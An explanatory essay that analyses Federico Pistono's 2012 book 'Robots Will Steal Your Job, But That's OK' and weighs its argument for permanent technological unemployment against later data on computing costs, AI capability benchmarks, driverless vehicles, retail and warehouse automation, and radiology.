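# Federico Pistono's case for technological unemployment in "Robots Will Steal Your Job, But That's OK"

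## The book and the steps of its argument

*Robots Will Steal Your Job, But That's OK* is a 2012 book for general readers by Federico Pistono, an Italian computer scientist and activist. It was part of a wave of writing on automation that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Pistono argued that machines and software were improving so fast that they would take over most human work before the economy could produce enough other jobs. The resulting unemployment, he argued, would last even after business picked up.

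### The author and the book

Federico Pistono earned a computer science degree from the University of Verona, took an online Stanford course in machine learning, and graduated from Singularity University in 2012, according to *Federico Pistono*, his profile on the robotics site Robohub. Singularity University, then housed at NASA's Ames site in Silicon Valley, is a training programme that teaches people to apply fast-growing technologies to large social problems. Pistono was 26 when he presented his argument in Vienna in November 2012. In that talk, *Robots Will Steal Your Job, but That's OK* (2012), he said he had helped start the Zeitgeist Movement, an activist group critical of the market economy, about four years earlier.

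Pistono began the book in October 2011, after giving up on a thousand-page manifesto about how to fix society. He ran a crowdfunding campaign, which Indiegogo's *Federico Pistono* page still lists, put chapters online as he went, and published the paperback himself through CreateSpace, a print-on-demand service. He later posted the text on the blogging site Steemit, starting with the preface, introduction and first chapter. In that first post, whose title begins *Hi Steem community!*, he explains that he chose to write about technology displacing labour because he thought people were overlooking it.

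Sources disagree about when the book came out. The date that best fits the evidence is 23 October 2012, which a bookseller's record gives for the paperback of Pistono's *Robots Will Steal Your Job, But That's OK* (2012). Some sources give 21 February 2012, which is almost certainly too early. Blackman (2012), in *Robots Will Steal Your Job, but that's OK*, called the book "soon-to-be-released" on 16 February, which fits either date, but Danaylov (2012), in *Federico Pistono*, was still introducing it as an upcoming book on 11 June. An interview from August pointed to a November release. The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN) lists a second edition from January 2014.

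The book has three parts. The first, "Automation and Unemployment", makes the economic case, mostly with figures from the United States, though Pistono thought it held for most industrialised countries. The second is about work and happiness, and the third offers practical advice on living with less paid work. A reader can accept the first part and reject the others. The blogger Mike Shedlock did roughly that in MishTalk's *You Are About to Become Obsolete; Perhaps You Already Are*, written when only five chapters were online. He asked what would happen if Pistono were half right, and people lost their jobs without getting the pleasant life that was supposed to follow.

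### What kind of unemployment

Cyclical unemployment rises in a recession and falls when spending recovers. Structural unemployment persists through the recovery, typically because unemployed people lack the skills employers want or live far from the vacancies. Technological unemployment is the loss of jobs to machines or software, and it can be temporary. A typist whose firm buys word processors, for example, may find another job within a month. Pistono meant a lasting loss, which he described in his introduction as structural and "chronically irreversible". This is a stronger claim than "structural" usually implies, since retraining or moving can end ordinary structural unemployment.

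Most economists in 2012 did not expect this. They call the belief that labour-saving machines permanently reduce the total number of jobs the Luddite fallacy, after the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the early nineteenth century. They consider it a fallacy because automation also creates jobs, through what they call compensation effects. Economics Help's *The Luddite Fallacy* gives the example of automated looms, which made clothes cheaper. People could then buy more clothes or spend the savings on something else, and either way somebody had to make the extra goods. New products also create new tasks. In Project Syndicate's *King Ludd is Still Dead*, published the month the paperback appeared, the economist Kenneth Rogoff wrote that displaced people had by and large found other work, possibly after a long and painful adjustment, but he asked "for how much longer" this would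 continue.

The American job market made that a natural question. In his first chapter, Pistono reported that employers had added 117,000 jobs in July 2011, fewer than the roughly 130,000 needed each month to keep up with population growth. The official unemployment rate was 9.1%, or 16.1% counting people who had given up looking and part-timers who wanted full-time work. Only 58.1% of the population had a job, the lowest share in nearly three decades. He also cited a calculation by the Berkeley economist Laura D'Andrea Tyson that even 208,000 new jobs every month would not close the gap until 2023. By January 2012 the official rate had fallen to 8.3%, but labour-force participation, the share of adults working or looking for work, was 63.7% and falling.

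These figures show a bad recovery but not its cause. Employment would look much the same two or three years after a financial crisis if households and firms were spending too little, and in early 2012 nobody could tell from the totals alone how far it would recover. Pistono acknowledged this uncertainty more readily than his title suggests, writing that it was "entirely conceivable that we are all wrong" and that the economists could be right.

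### What he took from others

The "we" in that sentence included three earlier works. Jeremy Rifkin's *The End of Work* (1995) predicted that information technology would eliminate tens of millions of jobs. A passage from it, reproduced in Fabius Maximus' *Let's prepare now for the job apocalypse* (2020), contains the core of Pistono's later argument about replacement jobs. In the past, Rifkin wrote, a new sector had always hired the workers an old one laid off. Now agriculture, manufacturing and services were all cutting jobs at the same time, and the only new sector, knowledge work, employed a small elite.

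Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur, made the case again in *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009), and Pistono named him as an inspiration. Ford held that automation would inevitably lead to structural unemployment among both skilled and unskilled workers. He still stood by the book sixteen years later in *Download my free book about how AI will automate jobs*, where he said its central thought experiment did not depend on the details of the technology. Pistono tied his argument much more closely to one technical trend, the growth of computing power.

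The third work was *Race Against the Machine* (2011), by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Pistono agreed with their analysis of the jobs crisis but disliked their remedies, which were better education, reformed economic incentives and more entrepreneurship. He thought Brynjolfsson and McAfee treated the existing system, and even human nature, as nearly fixed. He called Ford's solutions neither feasible nor, in most cases, desirable.

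Pistono presented this as a disagreement about solutions only, and in Vienna he said the two MIT economists had "pretty much the same thesis" as Ford. But he and the economists seem to have disagreed about the diagnosis too. They recommended education and new firms, so they presumably believed that workers could learn new skills and that new firms would hire them, and Pistono doubted both.

### The argument in five steps

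Pistono did not number his claims, but they form a chain:

1. Computing improves exponentially, which means that its power keeps doubling.
2. Machines therefore become able to do most human jobs, without needing general intelligence.
3. Competition forces firms to use them.
4. Displaced workers cannot retrain in time, and new occupations employ too few people to absorb them.
5. Unemployment becomes structural, and when it reaches 30 or 40% the economy collapses.

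The first two steps are in the book's fourth chapter, *Information Technology*. Pistono expected the computing trend to last at least another 30 years. He described the technological singularity, a hypothetical moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and change becomes unpredictable, but set it aside as speculative. He also thought the economy could change permanently without "strong AI", by which he meant a machine that could pass for a human in conversation.

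Steps 3 to 5 appear most plainly in *Robots will steal your job, but that's okay*, an essay that the website io9 ran in 2012, before the book was out. Pistono observed that unskilled workers who lost their jobs to earlier automation had moved to employers like Walmart. He argued that if Walmart automated, its competitors would have to do the same to survive, and the jobs would not come back. He then asked what millions of middle-aged, unskilled workers would do, and answered that there was nothing for them within the present system. *Review — "Robots Will Steal Your Job ..." by Federico Pistono*, a reader's chapter-by-chapter summary, quotes the same answer from the book, so the essay is a fair guide to Part I on this point.

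An economist who rejects the conclusion can still accept much of the argument. Step 3 describes ordinary competition, which also spread the mechanical loom. It also gives the opposing view some support, because rivals who all automate will undercut one another, and lower prices are one of the compensation effects.

Step 2 does not follow from step 1 alone, because a faster computer can do more of the work in a job only if that work can be done by adding computing power. Pistono made the step more plausible by not assuming human-level machines. Other writers thought the whole case depended on them. Kevin Drum wrote in *Yes, Luddites Were Wrong. So Was Thomas Malthus* (Mother Jones, 2013) that his own version assumed machines would fairly soon become about as intelligent as people.

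Drum's assumption is bolder, but it also supports the later steps of the argument. If machines can do anything a person can do, they could also take any new job the economy created, leaving displaced workers with nowhere to go. At step 2, Pistono assumes only that machines can do most of today's jobs, which leaves some work that people do better. Whether that work would provide enough paid jobs is a question of fact, so his argument depends mostly on step 4.

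Step 4 combines a claim about time with a claim about numbers. If only the claim about time is true, a lorry driver who loses his job at fifty may never find another, but his daughter will not train as a driver, and unemployment will fall as his generation retires. This is Rogoff's long and painful adjustment. For unemployment to be permanent, Pistono needs either too few new occupations or displacement so much faster than learning that each new skill loses its value before people have had much use from it. Exponential growth matters most to his case in the second scenario.

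Socialist Standard's *Robots* (2013), a critical review of the book, states the condition more exactly than Pistono did. The reviewer cites Karl Marx's point that money a firm has spent on machinery can no longer pay the workers it dismissed, who then depend on new investment elsewhere. Marx granted that some of this investment would come, but the reviewer adds that it would help little if every industry were mechanising at once and kept doing so. He also complains that Pistono claimed to have heard no good counter-arguments and then failed to rebut the existing ones in detail. The complaint is fair as applied to the essay, where Pistono's main support for step 4, apart from a table of American occupations, is that no economist, entrepreneur or futurist had given him a convincing answer about where displaced workers would find jobs, but people in earlier periods could seldom have named the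 jobs of the next half-century either.

Pistono asserted the 30 or 40% in step 5 without a calculation. He wrote of a "snowball effect", presumably because people without wages buy less, so others lose their jobs too. American unemployment peaked at about 25% in 1933, so he had in mind something worse than the Great Depression. His diagnosis does not depend on the number, because if automation held unemployment at 15% through several recoveries, he would be right about technological unemployment even without a collapse.

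### Dates, and a concession

Pistono was imprecise about timing. In the essay he said the problem was one for "right now", not for ten years' time. In Vienna he suspected that automation would take most unfulfilling jobs "within our lifetime". He also spoke of a "choke point" within fifty years, and of trouble for truck drivers within five to ten. Counted from 2012, the fifty years run to 2062 and the ten ended in 2022, so the prediction about truck drivers is the best early test of his judgement.

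In June 2014 he published an essay with CNBC, *Get ready, robots are going to steal your job* (listed under 9 June in BIEN 2014). He still saw technology as the main cause of weak job growth, but he now wrote that technological unemployment was "not an inevitability", because society could probably come up with "millions of new but unnecessary jobs". These would raise economic output without creating anything of value to society.

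Pistono had already raised this idea in his 2012 Vienna talk, where he quoted the futurist Buckminster Fuller's 1970 complaint that people keep inventing jobs, down to inspectors of inspectors, because they believe everyone must earn a living. At the time, though, he used the quotation to attack existing jobs, not as a reason to doubt his forecast.

This is a serious reason to doubt the forecast. If new jobs can always appear, the claim about numbers in step 4 is not necessarily true, and step 5 becomes one of several possible outcomes. Pistono kept the claim about time, and in the 2014 essay he still warns of millions of middle-aged, unskilled people with no hope of another job. That warning is hard to reconcile with the idea that unnecessary jobs can always be created, because an employer could presumably give such a job to almost anybody, including a former truck driver.

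The concession also makes the thesis harder to test. The 2012 forecast is wrong if employment keeps pace with automation over the period Pistono had in mind. The 2014 version is compatible with full employment, because he could reply that the new jobs were unnecessary, and he gave no way to tell which jobs are unnecessary.

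## Exponential computing and the speed of human learning

Pistono spent a chapter on the arithmetic of doubling before he turned to computers, because he thought even well-educated people misjudge it. His claim that workers cannot retrain in time depends on that arithmetic.

### Doubling

A quantity grows exponentially if it grows by the same factor in every equal period. If it starts at N0 and doubles every d years, then after t years it has reached

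N(t) = N0 · 2^(t/d)

Ten doublings multiply the starting amount by 1,024, and twenty multiply it by about a million. In *Chapter 3*, Pistono explains a shortcut for estimating the doubling time of slow growth by dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate. A debt at 7% interest therefore doubles in about ten years. The shortcut fails at the rates common in computing, since it gives a doubling time of 0.7 years for growth of 100% a year, when the actual time is one year.

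Pistono took the chapter's theme from Albert Bartlett, a physicist at the University of Colorado who had lectured on exponential growth more than 1,600 times. The main example is also Bartlett's, although Pistono did not credit him for it. Bacteria in a glass double every minute and fill it after 60 minutes. After 55 minutes, five doublings remain, so the glass is 1/2^5, or about 3%, full. Pistono's audiences usually guessed between 50% and 90%. *The AI Bottle* (Toback, 2026) describes Bartlett's version, in which a bottle fills at noon and still looks 97% empty at five minutes to twelve.

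The example shows that growth can look negligible until shortly before it overwhelms everything, and Pistono wanted readers to remember this about computers. It also shows that growth stops when the container is full, which mattered at least as much to Bartlett because he was lecturing about population and energy.

Pistono also wrote that an exponential curve takes off at a "knee". This is a mistake, because there is no special date at which steady doubling becomes fast. The knee's position depends on how the chart is drawn. Stretching the vertical axis moves the knee, and on a logarithmic scale, where each step up multiplies the quantity by the same factor, the curve is a straight line.

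### Kurzweil's figures

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Pistono relied more on the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose thesis of accelerating returns holds that technological progress is exponential and that its rate of growth also rises. Kurzweil treated the chip as the fifth technology to carry the trend, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. His measure was price-performance, the computing speed that a unit of money buys. Pistono repeated his doubling times, which work out as follows:

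| Period | Doubling time | Doublings | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910–1950 | 3 years | about 13 | about 10,000-fold |
| 1950–1966 | 2 years | 8 | 256-fold |
| Thirty years at the later rate | 1 year | 30 | about a billion-fold |

The last row matches Pistono's claim in the io9 essay that computers had become thousands of times more powerful and millions of times cheaper in thirty years, since a thousand times a million is a billion. But he started from room-sized machines that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and by 1982 anyone could buy a personal computer for a few thousand.

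The claim that speed per unit cost was "now doubling every year" was also out of date. It came from a 2001 essay by Kurzweil, and Pistono was still repeating it in his 2014 CNBC column.

### What a dollar of computing buys

The research group Epoch AI calculated that the average performance per dollar spent on AI chips rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years (90% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3). Price-performance hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so Pistono's figure of one doubling a year was about right for a short time. Over a longer period it was too high. Nvidia's GB300, on sale since 2025, offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100 from 2016, whereas nine yearly doublings would have given 512 times.

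Other measurements also show slower growth than he assumed. An earlier Epoch AI study of graphics processors, the chips that now run most AI, found a doubling time of 2.07 years for the chips common in machine-learning research and 2.95 years for the top chips. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that raw speed doubled every 1.4 to 1.7 years between the mid-2000s and 2025, at the levels of numerical precision most relevant to AI. But launch prices doubled about every five years, so speed per dollar doubled roughly every two to two and a half years.

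Price-performance is still growing exponentially, as Pistono expected, but the doubling time has not kept shrinking as accelerating returns would require. Between 2012 and 2026, computing per dollar would have grown about 16,000-fold if it had doubled every year, compared with about 300-fold if it had doubled every 1.7 years.

But chips are only part of the cost of getting a result. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks has fallen five- to tenfold a year. Hardware improving by 49% a year can explain only a small part of that. On this measure, Pistono's yearly doubling was far too cautious, although Gundlach and colleagues add that much of the progress in top scores has required more expensive models.

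The doublings also take more and more work. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues calculated that keeping Moore's law going required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chip density grew at a steady rate because firms kept increasing their research effort, while each researcher contributed less. Pistono inferred from the smooth curve that it would continue for at least another 30 years, but the curve does not show how much more research each doubling required.

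Pistono extended the computing curve for decades, which is in tension with his suggestion that constant economic growth is ecologically unsustainable. Bartlett's bacteria illustrate why it might be. He did concede that computing would eventually hit physical limits and slow down. He could also reply that computing is much further from those limits than the economy is, because making more cars takes more steel, while a faster chip need not be any bigger. Data from Del Sozzo and colleagues give this some support. Between 2007 and 2025, the power rating of Nvidia's top chip rose about sixfold, from 171 to 1,100 watts, while the trend they fitted to its speed implies a more than 10,000-fold increase.

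The reply supports a shorter period of growth than it seems to. If chips could still improve a million-fold before reaching physical limits, that would be only 20 doublings, or 34 years at the current pace. The doublings could also end before then if the economy stopped growing, because each one may need more researchers than the last, and it would be difficult to pay them.

### From computing power to paid work

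A payroll program still only does payroll when it runs on a chip a thousand times faster. Cheaper computing can threaten a job only after somebody finds a method for doing that job's work by computer.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to measure the contribution of better methods. They trained small language models using the public training recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, and compared them at the same amount of computation. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Price-performance that doubles every 1.7 years would have improved about 12-fold over the same six years, so better methods seem to have mattered at least as much as better chips. The models were tiny by current standards and the tests were fairly easy, so the exact numbers may not hold for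 large models.

Ability can also change at a very different pace from computing power. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. The model's loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A probability of 100% scores 0 and a probability of 50% scores 0.69, so lower is better.

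OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published this measure for the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to 13 of these models, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. This means the probability that a typical model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second. METR has since put the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish summary in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

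This acceleration is good evidence against the view that progress was running out. It is weaker evidence for Pistono's mechanism, since chips did not start improving seven times faster in February 2026. In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) gives a more ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then two years of research produced gains all at once. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts it.

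Loss also misses a lot. Mowshowitz points out that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. In the most important of these, reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning at all. Conversely, Techkoll reports that two broad indices of ability show no break in 2026 to match the one in loss. Epoch AI looked for an earlier acceleration, around the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, and found it in three of four measures.

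*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes closer to Pistono's question because it uses real paid work. Its 240 freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, graphic design, video and web development, took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Human graders judge whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's work. In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to that standard. By July 2026 the record was 16.1%, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report by 新智元. In November Anthropic announced 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

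Some of the rise to July came from changes to the set-up around the models. A second agent now criticised each draft as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes, and the leading model had a budget of up to $150 per project, three times the limit for the other models. An employer would hardly care whether the gains came from the model or the set-up, since even $150 is well below the projects' average value of about $600.

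These results strongly support Pistono's view that machines would take on skilled work before they could do everything a person can. They do not show how many jobs are at risk, because an occupation includes many tasks. A freelance designer, for example, also has to find clients and work out what they want. The index also leaves out all physical work. An agent that fails at nearly three projects in five needs somebody to catch the failures, and AI is still poor at this. 新智元 reports that automated graders overstated the scores of two recent models by a factor of 2.5 to 3. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own tasks, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

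### The race against retraining

Pistono concluded that technology was advancing "simply too quickly" for newly unemployed people to learn new jobs. He did not quantify this, but at his rate of one doubling a year, a dollar would buy 32 times as much computing when a worker finished five years of retraining as when she started. At the 49% annual growth that Epoch AI measured, the factor is about 7. If we instead use the falling price of achieving a given benchmark score, the factor is at least 3,000.

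None of these is a number of jobs. The argument works only if job losses keep pace with computing power, and Pistono assumed this without defending it. If machines replace 1% of jobs this year and losses double every year along with computing power, machines would be replacing 32% of jobs a year five years from now, and no training scheme could cope. But if each doubling brings only another 2% of today's jobs within reach, because the remaining jobs are progressively harder to automate, then machines would replace 2% of today's jobs every year. Losses would not accelerate, even though computing power would be growing just as fast.

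Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and it probably differs between occupations. Someone who retrains as a nurse has little to fear from 32 times the computing power if machines are held back by a lack of dexterity, or of legal permission to give an injection.

Pistono's second reason for pessimism was that schools had prepared people for repetitive work, while new occupations demanded flexibility and entrepreneurship. But by 2014 he was running an online learning start-up called Esplori, so he seems to have thought this could change.

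His argument is more convincing when it is based on what AI can do rather than on hardware. Suppose a student began a two-year course in October 2025 in 3D modelling, one of the fields in the Remote Labor Index. At that time the best agent could complete one project in forty across the whole index. Thirteen months later, with almost a year of her course left, a better agent could complete about two in five. She may well find work when she finishes, since clients may want more 3D models once they are cheaper, but she had no way of knowing that when she enrolled. A displaced worker of fifty faces the same uncertainty, with fewer years left to recover from a wrong choice.

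## The machines he pointed to and what became of them

Pistono supported his claim about jobs by pointing to machines that he said already existed or soon would. For several of them he gave a date or a number of workers, so those claims can be checked fourteen years later.

### Drivers

In his Vienna talk, Pistono said he had sat in Google's self-driving car, and that it "never crashes" and drove better than any human. He also said that 3.6 million Americans, or 2.6% of the population, drove for a living. The 2.6% is roughly their share of people with jobs, as they made up only a little over 1% of the population.

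Google's project became Waymo, which by September 2026 offered driverless rides in 14 American cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 51,000 rides a day in California that month, 50% more than a year earlier. If a full-time driver completes 20 trips a day, Waymo was doing the work of about 2,500 drivers there, although some passengers might not have paid for a human driver. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California that quarter, or six per million miles, counting any contact however slight. Remote staff stepped in about four times per 100 rides. Waymo's whole fleet was roughly 4,000 cars in October, and the company reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

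The trouble Pistono expected for truck drivers by 2022 did not come. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) describes a sector that was full of failed start-ups in the early 2020s and was only beginning to show "signs of life" in 2026. The developer Aurora had driven 440,000 autonomous miles by June 2026, which would take one long-haul driver between four and five years at about 100,000 miles a year. Its competitor Kodiak had still not launched its driverless long-haul service in September but expected to by the end of the year, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). California issued its first permits for testing autonomous trucks only in August, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed, as Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*.

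The number of driverless trucks may soon grow quickly. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) gives a target of 1,000 Aurora-equipped trucks a year by the end of 2026. Even if each truck replaced three drivers, because it can run while a driver would have to sleep, that would remove only 3,000 of about 2.2 million jobs a year. Pistono could reply that exponential growth starts this way. If output doubled every year, after eight years it would match the whole American market for new heavy trucks, about 250,000 a year. But output may not double every year, and he had expected the effect on drivers to show more than a decade before then.

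### What happens if Walmart automates

Pistono imagined shops that worked like giant vending machines. In Vienna, he asked what would happen if Walmart, with its 2.1 million employees, automated.

If a supermarket chain replaces half its staff with machines and cuts its prices, a competitor that still pays full wages must either match those prices at a loss or buy the machines too. Once every chain has automated, none has an advantage, and if people buy about as much as before, the industry employs half as many people. Shops would also stop taking in unskilled workers displaced from other industries, which was Pistono's main worry. Brookings (2017) counted about 8 million retail clerks and cashiers in the United States, or 6% of the workforce.

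Pistono's chain of events starts only if the machine costs less than a low-paid worker, and in shops it often did not. Axios' *Walmart's robot army* (2019) reports that Walmart announced 3,900 robots for its 4,700 American stores that year: 1,500 floor cleaners, 1,200 truck unloaders, 300 shelf scanners and 900 towers that dispensed online orders. Axios' *Robots vs. retail workers* reports that Walmart later dropped the shelf scanners, by then in 500 stores, because it found that people could do the job just as well. Amazon opened small shops with no checkouts, then announced in January 2026 that it would close them. Pistono's scenario would make such projects harder to justify, since displaced workers competing for shop jobs would hold wages down.

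Amazon's warehouses are a better test because the robots did arrive there. The company had about 30,000 in 2016 and 55,000 in 2017, according to Brookings, and reached a million in 2025 by its own count. Slashdot's *As Robots Move Into Amazon's Warehouses, What's Happening To Its Human Workers?* describes a worker who stacked 25-pound bins until a mechanical arm took over, and who then looked after several robots. Amazon's annual reports show 88,400 employees at the end of 2012 and 1.6 million at the end of 2021. Cheap, fast delivery led people to order more, and filling the extra orders took more workers than the robots replaced. Competitors had to follow, much as Pistono said they would, but for a decade the result was an enormous new employer of unskilled people.

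That may be ending. Amazon had about 1.56 million employees at the end of 2024, slightly fewer than three years earlier. Walmart still has about 2.1 million worldwide, the number Pistono gave in 2012, partly because it sold foreign chains such as Asda in Britain. Its American staff grew from 1.4 million in 2017 to about 1.6 million. Walmart's executives have said they expect the American workforce to grow more slowly as they automate, but not to shrink. Even without dismissals, slower growth would be enough to cause some of the harm Pistono described, because people laid off elsewhere, such as truck drivers, would find fewer new jobs at these companies.

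### Factories, newsrooms and printed houses

Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles much of the world's electronics, employed 1.2 million people in 2012. Pistono said it was about to deploy a million robots, and in his 2014 CNBC column he wrote that it had already installed hundreds of thousands. According to press reports in 2016, its Chinese factories had about 40,000.

According to the same column, Canon would rely entirely on robots to build its cameras by 2015. In August 2015, the Japanese press reported that full automation was still a plan, now for 2018. By then, phones were a much bigger threat than robots to people who made cameras. Worldwide shipments of digital cameras have fallen by more than 90% since 2010.

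Pistono understood this kind of job loss, in which a new product destroys an old industry without anyone automating it. In Vienna he compared Kodak with Instagram. Kodak had 145,000 employees in 1984 and went bankrupt in 2012, the year Facebook bought Instagram, which had 13 employees, for $1 billion. But the comparison leaves out the workers who made the phones people took the pictures on, including a good part of Foxconn's 1.2 million.

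He was right that software could write news. He claimed that by 2014 algorithms were producing articles on property, finance and sport that readers could not tell from a journalist's. The Associated Press began automating its company earnings reports that year and went from about 300 a quarter to more than 3,000, so reporters had not previously been writing most of these stories. American journalism lost more than a quarter of its jobs between 2008 and 2018, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the decline mainly to the internet and social media, which took readers and advertising away from newspapers.

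His boldest example was the printed house. In the io9 essay, he thought it possible that "within this decade" a giant printer would produce a two-storey concrete house in less than a day, with no humans except a few supervisors and designers. Builders now print houses, but more slowly, and the machine does only part of the work. At a development of about 100 homes in Georgetown, Texas, the printer took around three weeks to print the walls of each house, and ordinary crews built the foundations and roofs.

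### Radiologists and housemaids

Pistono thought a radiologist would be easier to replace than a housemaid, according to the reader's chapter-by-chapter summary of the book. Radiologists train for many years to interpret medical scans, but much of their work is recognising patterns in images, which computers were learning to do. Almost anyone can fold a towel, yet this was nearly impossible for robots. The comparison is a good one because it separates what is difficult for people from what is difficult for machines.

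Others soon said much the same about radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said the outlook for radiology jobs was quite negative over the following five to ten years, a period that has now ended.

Software for reading mammograms has become very good. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening ...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, software scored each image for risk, and most low-risk images went to only one radiologist. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Interim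 results had shown that AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The 44% saving is less of a threat to the profession than it sounds, because it applies to only one task. If screening mammograms took up a tenth of a radiologist's time, the saving would be about 4% of the job. Most of the saving also came from dropping the second reader, which American clinics usually don't have.

Demand for radiologists has meanwhile risen. The American Medical Association counted 28,444 radiologists treating patients in 2000 and 37,068 in 2019, although their share of all doctors treating patients fell from about 4.4% to 4.3%. According to *Three Ways to Think About AI and Jobs*, the number of radiologists has grown by 17% since 2016, their average pay has risen from about $350,000 to $570,000, and vacancy rates are close to record highs.

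One explanation is that the job includes much more than looking at images. The economist David Autor makes this point in Daniel (2025), *Your A.I. radiologist will not be with you soon*. Radiologists also choose which scan to do, carry out procedures and discuss results with other doctors. In addition, an ageing population needs more scans.

Another explanation is the law. In *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* (2025), West argues that radiologists have protections most workers lack. American patients may not use AI in place of a radiologist, clinics cannot bill for a reading done by AI alone, and malpractice insurance does not cover such readings. He checked ten randomly chosen AI radiology products and found none that patients could legally use themselves. Only one had a billing code, and it also required human work.

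A commenter, titotal, replied that patients were never likely to buy their own readings, and that the realistic danger for radiologists is hospitals sending scans to an AI company. If the law forbids that, titotal argued, one reason may be that the software is not good enough yet. West answered that approval depends on many things besides safety and effectiveness. Both points can be true. The Swedish trial is good evidence for software working alongside a radiologist, but it did not test software working alone.

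West also notes that the number of radiologists is a poor guide to demand, because the number of training places limits it. A fall in demand should show up in pay instead. Pay has risen well ahead of inflation, so by that measure the profession is thriving. But we can't infer from this what would happen if the law changed. As long as the law requires a radiologist's signature on every scan, software that speeds up the reading makes each signature more valuable.

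Other workers are less certain to get the same protection than West suggests. Another commenter, Nick Laing, expects professions to fight hard against being replaced, and the Teamsters' lawsuit in California is an example from outside medicine. But cashiers and warehouse workers, who are much closer to the people Pistono was worried about, have no licence to defend.

Housemaids have kept their jobs too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.5 million maids and housekeepers in both 2008 and 2018, though by 2018 robot vacuum cleaners had been around for 16 years. Pistono's ranking did not predict who would lose work, but it was probably right about the technology, since software now reads scans well, while robot vacuums do only one of a housemaid's tasks.

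### Counting the jobs at risk

In his 2014 column Pistono also cited an Oxford University estimate that 47% of American jobs were at risk within 20 years. The estimate comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. They started with official descriptions of 702 occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged by hand whether computers could do all the work in each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those 70, using nine features such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for every occupation. The 47% is the share of workers in occupations with a probability above 70%. It is an estimate of what machines could technically do, not of how many people would lose their jobs.

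The method treats everyone in an occupation alike. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn instead used a survey in which workers described their own tasks. Many people in occupations considered high-risk spent time working in groups or dealing with customers face to face, which seemed hard to automate. They estimated that only 9% of jobs were at high risk, both in the United States and on average across 21 countries.

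Neither number is much use as a forecast now, because both depend on what researchers in the 2010s thought would be difficult for computers. For example, Frey and Osborne treated creative work as relatively safe, but AI agents now complete some paid design projects.

The 2022 Bureau of Labor Statistics study took a simpler approach. For 27 occupations that well-known books and papers on automation had used as examples, it compared employment growth in 1999–2009 and 2008–18 with the bureau's projections for 2019–29. If a new wave of machines were destroying jobs, employment in these occupations should have fallen faster over time.

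The study put ten of its 27 occupations, including truck drivers, cleaners and freight handlers, in a group that only recent robots and AI were likely to affect. Employment in this group grew by 13.9% between 2008 and 2018, about twice as fast as employment overall. Earlier computing had already affected the other 17, including cashiers, journalists and programmers, and employment in those grew by only 2.7%. Together the 27 occupations made up about 21% of American jobs in both 2008 and 2019.

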